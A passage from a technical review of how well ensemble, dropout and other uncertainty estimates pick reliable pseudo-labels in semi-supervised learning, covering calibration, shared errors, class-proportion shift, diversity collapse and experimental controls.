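These figures use the same scale, on which a random ordering scores 1. The disagreement score here is the average of the networks' highest probabilities minus the confidence of the averaged prediction. It is zero when all the networks choose the same class, so it leaves most images tied, and the standard deviation that UPS uses would probably do better. Still, averaged confidence is simpler and was better at finding wrong labels in this test.

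Combining the two kinds of uncertainty helped little. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for limiting both expected loss and regret is a weighted sum $(1-\lambda)A^*+\lambda E^*$ of the true noise and the true regret, with $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1. They then looked for the best weighted sum of each method's estimates. On nine of the ten datasets, the best sum was typically only 3% to 9% closer to the ideal than the better single estimate, even with weights chosen on the test data. On most datasets there was little to gain, because noise and regret order the images similarly.

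The number of labels matters more. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 labels, a network with dropout scored 0.753 for ordering images by log-loss regret, much closer to random order than to the ideal. The score improved to 0.520 with 5,000 labels and 0.448 with 10,000. Semi-supervised experiments often start with far fewer than 2,000 labels, where the ordering is presumably no better.

The study also tested active learning with the true regret as the selection score. On the smaller datasets, this did about as well as random selection or worse. A perfect estimate of regret would therefore do poorly on an active-learning benchmark, and doing well on one doesn't show that an estimate finds the predictions with the most regret.

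Fifty annotators give only a rough estimate of $p^*$, and Paplhám and colleagues used only one network architecture per dataset and mostly three seeds.

### How much a deep ensemble leaves out

In their comparison of deep ensembles with the bootstrap, Jain and Bates give figures for absolute values. The table shows the size of the bootstrap's resampling part and of the ensemble's estimate when the seed part is 1:

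| Dataset | Training examples | Resampling part | Deep ensemble | Rank correlation, ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| AG News | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| ISIC (skin images) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Adding the two parts suggests that the ensemble captures about 88% of the bootstrap total on CIFAR-10 but only about half on ISIC. ISIC is the only dataset of the size common in semi-supervised learning, but the experiment on it also differs in using a small classifier on fixed pretrained features. The ensemble orders examples almost exactly as the seed part does. Jain and Bates don't report its rank correlation with the bootstrap total, so it is unclear how well the ensemble would order examples by that total.

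They also prove that, for large training sets, mutual information is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $p_k$ the true probability of class $k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ a measure of how strongly the prediction depends on the exact parameters. Doubling the training set thus halves the score for every example. A fixed limit becomes twice as lenient, while the order of the examples stays the same. The proof assumes that some setting of the network gives the true probabilities, which Jain and Bates concede is a doubtful assumption for deep networks.

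Two estimators can also rank examples similarly but differ greatly in scale. In a test on handwritten digits, researchers approximated the bootstrap by calculating how each training example influences a single network. The resulting uncertainty estimates correlated with those from dropout but were about ten times smaller.

Jiménez and colleagues went further than the bootstrap by drawing new training sets from an artificial process whose true function they knew. They trained ten networks on each of 20 sets and compared the spread of the predictions with the estimate from a single ensemble of ten. The ensemble's estimate was too low because it left out variation between training sets. The same was true of every other method they evaluated, including bootstrapped ensembles, so they recommend treating the estimates as lower bounds.

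### Method rankings that change with the data

When labels are few, it is risky to choose between dropout and an ensemble based on published comparisons. Zhan and colleagues compared six methods on five regression datasets with 30 to 500 training examples, drawing 50 training sets of each size. They scored each predicted distribution by the continuous ranked probability score, which penalizes distributions far from the actual outcome or too wide, so lower is better.

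The ranking of dropout and a deep ensemble can change with the dataset, the size of the training set and the random seed. On artificial data, the probability that dropout was better, judging from all 50 repetitions, was 0.014 with 30 training examples and 1.000 with 50. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout was better with 50 examples and the ensemble was better with 200. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, the probability that dropout was better was 0.450 with 200 examples, and the comparison was still inconclusive with 500.

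A true difference can also be too small to detect in one experiment. On the artificial data with 50 examples, dropout scored 0.192 on average and the ensemble 0.206, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017 between repetitions. If the two scores vary independently, a single new run of each would put dropout ahead only about 73% of the time. Many of the differences described earlier between pseudo-labeling methods were measured over three to five runs.

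In *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same team measured how far one run can be from the average of many. A single network that predicts both a value and its variance was the least stable. On the Seoul Bike dataset, at the least stable training size, one run's typical error was 93.6% of the average score, and only 5.9% of runs came within 10% of that average. Deep ensembles of such networks were also unstable at some intermediate training sizes, and adding data could increase the instability. Dropout mostly became steadier with more data. The team traces part of the instability to the standard loss for learning a variance, which has the same form as the loss that Sun and colleagues found unreliable for weighting numerical pseudo-labels. A modified loss substantially reduced the instability.

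Both studies rank methods by the quality of their whole predicted distribution, so their results concern the absolute size of the uncertainty estimates. They cover only regression and don't test whether a method correctly orders individual examples by uncertainty.

### Epistemic calibration

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes epistemic calibration, a stricter test than ordinary calibration, for problems with two classes. The test groups examples on which the sampled models give nearly the same set of predictions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_M$. In each group, it compares the variance of these predictions with their average squared distance from $a$, the share of the group's examples that belong to the positive class. The expected epistemic calibration error is the average difference between these two quantities over all groups.

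For the four predictions of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.23, the variance is 0.108. If 80% of such images belong to class A, the average squared distance between the predictions and that share is also 0.108, and the error is zero. If only 60% do, the distance is 0.148 and the error is 0.040.

The measure tests less than its name suggests. With $\bar\phi$ for the average prediction,

$$\frac1M\sum_m(a-\phi_m)^2-\frac1M\sum_m(\phi_m-\bar\phi)^2=(a-\bar\phi)^2,$$

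so the spread cancels out. In the second case, the error of 0.040 is simply the square of the gap between 0.80 and 0.60. Four models that all predict 0.80 would get the same error as the four that disagree. Apart from effects of the grouping, the measure checks the absolute value of the averaged prediction, separately for examples with high and low disagreement. It does not check whether the amount of disagreement is right.

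Hoarau proves that if a method is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its predictions carries no information about the label beyond what their average provides. A rule such as the UPS limit on the standard deviation can therefore improve the accuracy of pseudo-labels at a given averaged confidence only if the estimates are miscalibrated. Rizve and colleagues found that calibration error was lower where dropout passes agreed, which suggests that their estimates were miscalibrated.

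Hoarau turned CIFAR-10 into ten two-class problems, such as cat or not cat, using features from a network trained to compress images. Dropout and a similar method that switches off single connections were among the best calibrated, and random forests were the worst. On an artificial problem, a random forest's error fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than 50, so this measure, too, was worst with very few labels.

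### Errors that every sampled model shares

Jiménez and colleagues split the expected loss of a trained model into the noise in the data, the bias (the distance between the average model and the truth) and the variance of the models around their average. Disagreement among the models can measure only the variance. Bias remains even if the network is flexible enough to represent the true function, because training on limited data requires regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. Regularization pulls every model toward the same simplified answer.

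Their artificial regression problem shows the effect. On the left side of the input range, the true function oscillates quickly and there is almost no noise. Regularization made all the networks in the ensemble smooth over the oscillations in much the same way, so the epistemic estimate was low exactly where the predictions were wrong. The error reappeared as supposed noise, because a network that learns a variance from its own errors ends up with

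$$\hat\sigma^2(x)\approx\bigl(f(x)-\hat f(x)\bigr)^2+\sigma^2(x),$$

where $f$ is the true function, $\hat f$ the prediction and $\sigma^2$ the actual noise. If the true value is 1.0, there is no noise and every network predicts 0.2, the networks report a noise variance of 0.64 and no epistemic uncertainty.

In classification, the uncertainty estimates may not reveal the error, as with the networks described earlier that learned the same misleading cue. Suppose every cow in the labeled set stands on grass and every camel on sand, and five networks classify by the ground. All five give "camel" a probability of 0.98 for both an unlabeled photograph of a cow on a beach and one of a camel in a desert. Any score calculated from those predictions is the same for the two photographs, so no threshold can accept one and reject the other. Ranking by uncertainty fails too, because the misclassified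 cow ranks among the least uncertain examples. An exact posterior does not solve the problem if the labeled data and the prior favor parameter settings that rely on the ground.

The regret that Paplhám and colleagues measure includes shared errors, but they don't separate these errors from the rest, so their benchmark does not show how common shared errors are.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias with held-out labeled data or expert knowledge. They also note that methods that learn to predict a model's loss are robust to that model's bias, but need an additional model to predict the errors. The trust scores of Uzunoğlu and colleagues might be similarly robust. The labels used to train or check an error-predicting model must include cases like the cow on the beach, and a small labeled set may contain none.

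## Whether the estimates hold up during self-training

The benchmarks in the previous section tested networks trained on correct labels, usually thousands of them. In self-training, the first posterior is estimated from a few dozen or a few hundred labels, and the unlabeled pool may differ from the labeled set. Every later estimate comes from networks trained on pseudo-labels. Each of these conditions can lead sampled networks to agree on a wrong label.

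### Posteriors fitted to very few labels

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that networks can disagree less when labels are scarce, although in theory fewer labels leave more parameter settings plausible and should increase disagreement. They trained ensembles of ten small residual networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and computed the mutual information score on test images. The score rose as the training set shrank to a thousand images, then fell as it shrank further. Misclassified images had clearly higher scores than correctly classified ones when the training set was large, but nearly the same scores when it was small.

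Fellaji and Pennerath then varied the width of fully connected networks. On CIFAR-10 the score was low for wide networks trained on few images, where theory predicts a peak. Monte Carlo dropout showed much the same pattern as ensembles. Poor accuracy does not explain the low scores, since wider networks were more accurate than narrow ones on any given training set. They leave the cause open. Kirsch suggests that wide networks average internally, which could explain the effect of width but not the effect of having few labels.

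A fixed limit on disagreement would then accept too many pseudo-labels in the first round, when the teacher is least accurate. The point at which this starts probably depends on how the networks are trained. UPS began with 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels and strong image distortions, and its first selection was still about 95% correct, but many semi-supervised experiments use far fewer labels. Fellaji and Pennerath did not test semi-supervised training.

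Mistakes in the first round matter because later training rarely corrects them. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, ran FlexMatch, a successor to FixMatch with a separate threshold for each class, on two interlocking crescents of points. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much less accurate with two. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, the method corrected few of the remaining errors. Wen and colleagues then added better pseudo-labels, obtained by clustering the points, for five passes through the data. Over 20 runs, this helped most at the start of training and less a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. So the selection rule matters most when the posterior is based on the least data.

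Their own method gets its first pseudo-labels without an early classifier. It learns features without labels, then spreads the few human labels to images with similar features. On four image benchmarks, it was on average 7% more accurate than the baseline.

### Unseen classes and shifted class proportions

Unlabeled images from the web or a hospital archive may show things outside the network's classes. Any pseudo-label for such an image is wrong, because the network can only choose among the classes it knows. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) simulated this in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They trained a classifier for the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, using 400 labels per class and unlabeled images from four classes, some of which were not animals. If one of the four is not an animal, a quarter of the unlabeled images have no correct pseudo-label.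 They found that unlabeled images from mismatched classes could make the network perform worse than one trained on the labeled images alone. They did not retune the methods for the mismatched images, and doing so might have avoided some of the loss.

Disagreement can fail to identify unfamiliar images, even though the labeled data do not constrain the predictions for them. Fellaji and Pennerath tried to separate photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 test images by mutual information. For wide networks trained on few images, the score did worse than chance, because the house numbers tended to have lower scores than the CIFAR-10 images. A filter that keeps images with low scores would then prefer house numbers, for which no CIFAR-10 label can be right. The same reversal occurred for narrow networks trained on many images, and the researchers could not explain it.

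A pool can also contain the right classes in different proportions. Write $P_\ell$ for probabilities in the labeled set and $P_u$ for the unlabeled pool. If each class looks the same in both, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_u(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_\ell(y\mid x)\,\frac{P_u(y)}{P_\ell(y)}.$$

Suppose that 90% of the labeled images show cats and 10% show dogs, while the pool is evenly split. If the classifier gives an image a 0.90 probability of being a cat, correcting for the pool's class balance gives weights of 0.90 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.5 for cat and 0.10 × 0.5/0.1 = 0.5 for dog, so a pseudo-label of "cat" would be right only half the time. Parameter uncertainty does not reveal this problem because every network in an ensemble learns the same bias toward cats from the same labels. All of them may predict 0.90, which gives a standard deviation of zero.

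Correcting the tilt requires an estimate of the pool's proportions. Pham, Herrmann and Zabih (2025), in *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation*, first train a classifier $P(c\mid x)$ together with an estimate $\pi_y$ of the chance that an example of class $y$ has a label. They then estimate the share of class $c$ among all $N$ examples, labeled and unlabeled, as

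$$\hat\Psi(c)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[P(c\mid x_i)+\frac{a_i}{\pi_{y_i}}\bigl(\mathbb 1[y_i=c]-P(c\mid x_i)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for labeled examples and 0 for the rest. The first term averages the classifier's predictions, and the second corrects them by the classifier's errors on labeled examples. For example, take 1,000 examples, of which 100 have labels, with a labeling chance of 0.1 for every class. The classifier predicts 30% dogs overall, but on the labeled examples it predicts 25% when 35% are dogs. The correction adds 100 × 10 × 0.10/1,000 = 0.10, for an estimate of 40%. The estimator is "doubly robust" because it is unbiased if either the classifier or the labeling chances are right.

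Pham and colleagues tested the estimate on versions of CIFAR-10 with 500 labels for the most common class and about three for the rarest. They compared it with the estimate from SimPro, a method that estimates the class proportions from its own predictions during training. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true proportions, so estimating 60/40 for an even split gives 0.10.

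| Proportions in the pool | Estimation error: SimPro | Estimation error: doubly robust | Accuracy: FixMatch | Accuracy: SimPro | Accuracy: SimPro with the doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the labeled set | 0.071 | 0.017 | 62.9% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| Equal | 0.045 | 0.019 | 67.6% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Reversed | 0.040 | 0.039 | 59.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| Middle classes most common | 0.074 | 0.091 | 64.3% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
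| Both ends most common | 0.033 | 0.015 | 58.3% | 81.2% | 81.3% |

Training on the labeled images alone gave about 63% in every case, so FixMatch's pseudo-labels made results worse in the last case and in the case with reversed proportions. Most of the improvement over FixMatch comes from taking the pool's proportions into account, and the better estimate usually adds less than a point. The better estimate improved SimPro in nine of ten settings and a second method, BOAT, in eight. On CIFAR-100, where each class has few images, the estimates were poor and helped about as often as they hurt.

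The same correction can be applied to training itself. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, have a fixed teacher label the labeled examples as well as the unlabeled ones. The student then follows the gradient

$$g=g_{\text{true}}+\lambda\,\bigl(\tilde g_{\text{pseudo}}-g_{\text{pseudo}}\bigr),$$

where $g_{\text{true}}$ comes from the labeled examples with their true labels, $g_{\text{pseudo}}$ from the same examples with the teacher's labels, and $\tilde g_{\text{pseudo}}$ from the unlabeled examples. If both sets come from the same distribution, the two pseudo-label terms cancel on average, so the teacher's mistakes add noise but no bias. The best weight is

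$$\lambda^*=\frac{1}{1+r}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $r$ is the ratio of labeled to unlabeled examples in a batch, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the ordinary gradient and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance that the teacher's errors add. With $r=0.1$, the weight is 0.73 if $\sigma_e^2$ is a quarter of $\sigma^2$ and 0.18 if it is four times as large. Since nobody knows these variances in advance, Shoham and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during training. They report better results than ordinary pseudo-labeling when the teacher does badly on a subgroup of the data.

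This correction fails if the teacher has memorized the labeled examples. The teacher then gives them their true labels, so $g_{\text{pseudo}}$ equals $g_{\text{true}}$, and with $\lambda=1$ only the uncorrected pseudo-label gradient remains. The method therefore needs labeled examples that the teacher has not trained on, which ordinary self-training does not have. It also assumes that the labeled and unlabeled inputs come from the same distribution, so it does not correct for shifted proportions.

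### How shared pseudo-labels remove disagreement

After the first round, the sampled networks can also agree because they were trained on the same pseudo-labels. Take the disputed image from the four-network example, whose pseudo-label is A. Suppose training on it raises the fourth network's probability of class A from 0.23 to 0.95 and leaves the others at 0.99. The standard deviation falls from 0.33 to 0.017, well below the UPS limit of 0.05, although nobody has checked the image's true class. If one in five such images shows B, the pseudo-label A is still wrong for one in five of them. An exact posterior would also become too certain if it treated pseudo-labels as observations, as the two-hypothesis example showed.

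Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) observed this loss of diversity in their experiments in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*. An ensemble trained on pseudo-labels became less diverse on the pseudo-labeled examples but stayed diverse on the others. They measure diversity as the chance that two networks drawn from the ensemble predict different classes. If six of ten networks predict "cat" and four predict "dog", the chance is 0.48, and if training moves the split to nine and one, it falls to 0.18.

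Chen and colleagues use this effect to find an existing classifier's mistakes. An ensemble marks the examples on which it mostly disagrees with the classifier, and each gets a pseudo-label different from the classifier's answer. A new ensemble trains on these examples, which preserves the disagreement, and is then used to find more mistakes. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, one version of the method estimated the classifier's accuracy with at least 70% less error than existing methods. The method's guarantee requires the ensemble to be either right or divided on the mistakes it has not yet found. Chen and colleagues point out that a checking network can make mistakes similar to the classifier's, in which case the method overestimates the classifier's accuracy.

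Ordinary self-training teaches new networks to repeat the old answers. Random restarts, as in UPS, don't prevent this, because the new network scores the same images it has just trained on. One remedy would be to divide the pool and score each image only with networks that have not trained on its pseudo-label. Those networks could still learn the same mistakes from similar images.

*Self Training with Ensemble of Teacher Models* (2021) reports that calibration error rose in each iteration as more pseudo-labeled data entered training, so a threshold tuned in the first round will tend to admit more wrong labels later. An ensemble had a lower error than its individual members, and training the members on different subsamples lowered it further.

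Some ensembles have little diversity even before self-training. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes small classifiers, called heads, that share one frozen network. Because the heads receive the same features and labels, they can reach nearly the same decisions from different random starts, and adding more heads then adds little information. Training whole networks separately does not always help. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph. On classification tasks, the mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum, and the members kept agreeing on shifted data even though their errors grew.

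Networks that differ in more than their random starts stay more diverse. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021), which gives the clearest evidence, applied self-training to models that favor different kinds of features, such as shapes or textures. Ensembles of these models did better than ensembles of self-trained models that favored the same features and differed only in their random starts.

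### Controls for tuning and extra training

A semi-supervised method can look better than it is if the model it is compared with gets less tuning or training. In 2018, Oliver and colleagues gave 1,000 tuning trials to each method and to a network trained only on the labeled data. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the labels-only network had an error of 20.26%, pseudo-labeling 17.78% and the best semi-supervised method 13.13%. An earlier paper had reported that its method reduced the error from 34.85% to 12.36%, but in this test the same method reduced it only from 20.26% to 16.37%. The reduction was smaller because the well-tuned baseline was much better. A different architecture with strong regularization reached 13.4% without any unlabeled images. FixMatch later achieved much larger gains with few labels, which shows that semi-supervised learning can help considerably on CIFAR-10, but comparisons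 still need a tuned baseline.

Oliver and colleagues also objected to tuning on large labeled validation sets. By a standard bound, estimating a model's error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 validation images. People who had that many labels in a real project would train on them. The same objection applies to tuning thresholds on disagreement.

The amount of training needs a control too, because adding pseudo-labels usually means running more updates. Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, sorted photographs of the sky into seven types, using a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet. They kept the pretrained part frozen and trained only a small head. After a first stage on the labeled images, the head continued training either with pseudo-labels of at least 0.95 confidence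 or for the same number of updates on the labeled images alone. The table gives test accuracy over five seeds:

| Labeled share of 10,000 images | First stage | More updates, labeled images only | More updates, with pseudo-labels | Difference in points | Accepted labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.5% | 65.0% | 64.6% | −0.33 ± 0.62 | 94.6% |
| 3% | 70.0% | 70.1% | 69.4% | −0.65 ± 0.50 | 97.4% |
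| 5% | 70.8% | 70.9% | 70.6% | −0.36 ± 0.29 | 96.6% |
| 10% | 71.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 97.6% |
| 20% | 72.4% | 72.8% | 72.9% | +0.12 ± 0.88 | 97.3% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 73.5% | 73.3% | −0.18 ± 0.39 | 97.7% |

With 1% of the labels, pseudo-labeling seems to gain 1.1 points over the first stage, but extra training on the same 100 labeled images gains 1.5. Pseudo-labels did not clearly help at any share of labels. Nearly all the accepted ones were right, so a better filter for wrong labels would have had little to remove. Bou Dagher and colleagues attribute the lack of clear improvement to the selection of easy images. Clear skies were overrepresented among the accepted images at every share, and mixed clouds, the hardest type, were underrepresented.

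Another possible reason is that the test images apparently differ from the unlabeled pool, so labeling the pool more accurately might not have helped much. With 40% of the labels, the first-stage network was right on about 89% of the pool, counting both accepted and rejected predictions, but only 73% of the test images. Even with all 10,000 true labels, the network reached only 73.5%, so the experiment had room to show a gain with 1% of the labels, but little with 20% or 40%. It also used a single frozen network and no image distortions, on which FixMatch's success depends.

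### Starting from a large pretrained model

Oliver and colleagues found that fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet gave an error of 12.09% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, lower than any semi-supervised method they tested. Larger pretrained models have made this baseline much stronger, and a simple classifier on frozen DINOv2 features now reaches 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with few labels. In *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues therefore chose six harder datasets, including textures, satellite images, eye scans and driving scenes. They tested each dataset in two settings, with between one and 80 labels per class.

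They fine-tuned DINOv2 and CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, with LoRA and with AdaptFormer, which also trains only a small added part. To avoid labeled validation images, they chose the settings with seven measures that need no labels, such as how well the predicted classes match clusters in the features. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 12 settings:

| Training | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
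|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 55.7% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 51.6% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 56.3% | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| Self-training, one teacher | 54.7% | 56.7% | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| Self-training, two fine-tuning methods | 59.3% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 58.0% |
| Self-training, two fine-tuning methods and both pretrained models | 60.5% | 61.0% | 61.2% | 61.5% |

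In all four columns, FixMatch did worse than training without the unlabeled images. SoftMatch, which weights pseudo-labels by confidence instead of discarding the uncertain ones, helped with CLIP and hurt with DINOv2. Self-training with pooled teachers did best on average. Each teacher votes for one class, and the vote shares become the pseudo-label, so three votes for "forest" and one for "river" give 0.75 and 0.25. The student starts again from the pretrained model and trains once on all the pseudo-labels. Votes worked better than averaged probabilities because the most confident model would dominate the average.

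The gains come from teachers that differ in their pretraining and fine-tuning, not from samples from one posterior. The experiment does not test whether disagreement among the teachers identifies bad labels. Unlabeled data also do not always help: with DINOv2, LoRA and ten labels per class, training on the labeled driving scenes alone gave 71.7%, compared with 63.7% for the pooled method. The main comparison does not include the pooled teachers as a classifier on their own, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from pooling and how much from the unlabeled images.

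*Erasing the Bias* (2024) identifies a mistake that all adapters on one pretrained model can share. It reports that pretrained models fine-tuned for semi-supervised learning favor some groups of classes over others because their pretraining data are unbalanced. Its method, FineSSL, did worse on average than training on labeled images alone in all four columns of the later benchmark, though it did well on the satellite images.

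### A comparison that would isolate parameter uncertainty

To show that parameter uncertainty itself improves selection, an experiment would have to change only the score that ranks the unlabeled examples. Every version would use the same networks and pseudo-labels, and would accept the same number of examples per class in each round. The scores to compare would be confidence, how much predictions change when the image is distorted, and disagreement among separately trained networks. The confidence score should use the averaged prediction, because the UPS ablation showed that averaging alone improves pseudo-labels. A version with random selection would show whether selection helps at all, and one with extra updates on the labeled data would show whether pseudo-labels do.

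The experiment would need many seeds, because the spread between runs was at least 0.7 points in the CIFAR-10 comparison of CSA and UPS. With that spread, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 points requires about 31 independent runs of each version, and five runs of each can reliably detect only differences above about 1.2 points. Giving all versions the same labeled images and starting weights would reduce the number of runs needed, because the versions would then share much of the spread.

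Rizve and colleagues tested something close to one part of this design when they ran UPS with crops and flips instead of dropout. However, the two versions could accept different numbers of examples, and the comparison did not include an ensemble version.

Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko (2023), in *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training*, come closer. They ran the same self-training pipeline with two scores, ordinary confidence and the agreement of five heads on one network, on 13 small datasets with nine seeds each. The agreement score is the average inner product of the predictions of two different heads:

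$$s(x)=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m\neq k}\sum_c p_{m,c}\,p_{k,c}.$$

In the four-network example, the agreement score is 0.68 for the ambiguous image and 0.61 for the disputed one, compared with 0.98 when all the networks predict 0.99. Heads on shared features would otherwise agree, so their loss includes a term that rewards them for disagreeing on unlabeled examples while they fit the labeled ones. Without this term, the agreement score was about as badly calibrated as ordinary confidence.

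They labeled between 29 and 299 examples per dataset, either at random within each class or with a bias toward examples far from the class center along its main direction of variation. The table shows results with biased labeling, for three rules that decide how many pseudo-labels to accept:

| Acceptance rule | Average gain from the agreement score | Datasets with higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|
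| Fixed threshold of 0.8 | 2.6 points | 9 of 13 |
| Growing share of the pool | 3.3 points | 12 of 13 |
| Threshold chosen from an error bound | 2.0 points | 11 of 13 |

The second rule is the fairest test because it accepts roughly the top 40% of examples in the first round, whichever score ranks them. Most gains were small compared with the spread between runs, and much of the average gain came from a few datasets. On Mushrooms, where the task is to tell edible from poisonous species, self-training by confidence lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 63.0%, while the agreement score raised it to 77.6%. When the labeled examples were chosen at random, the two scores performed about equally well. The advantage thus appeared when the labeled examples were unrepresentative, which isn't tested by removing labels at random from standard benchmarks.

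Odonnat and colleagues did not include a version based on image distortions or one based on the heads' averaged confidence. The second omission matters because their score is mostly a function of the average. Expanding the sum gives

$$s(x)=\sum_c\bar p_c^{\,2}-\frac{V}{M-1},$$

where $V$ is the variance between heads, added up over the classes. With five heads, the variance counts for only a quarter of its value, and with many heads it drops out. The experiment supports replacing one network's confidence with the combined prediction of diverse heads when the labels are a biased sample, but it can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of averaging.
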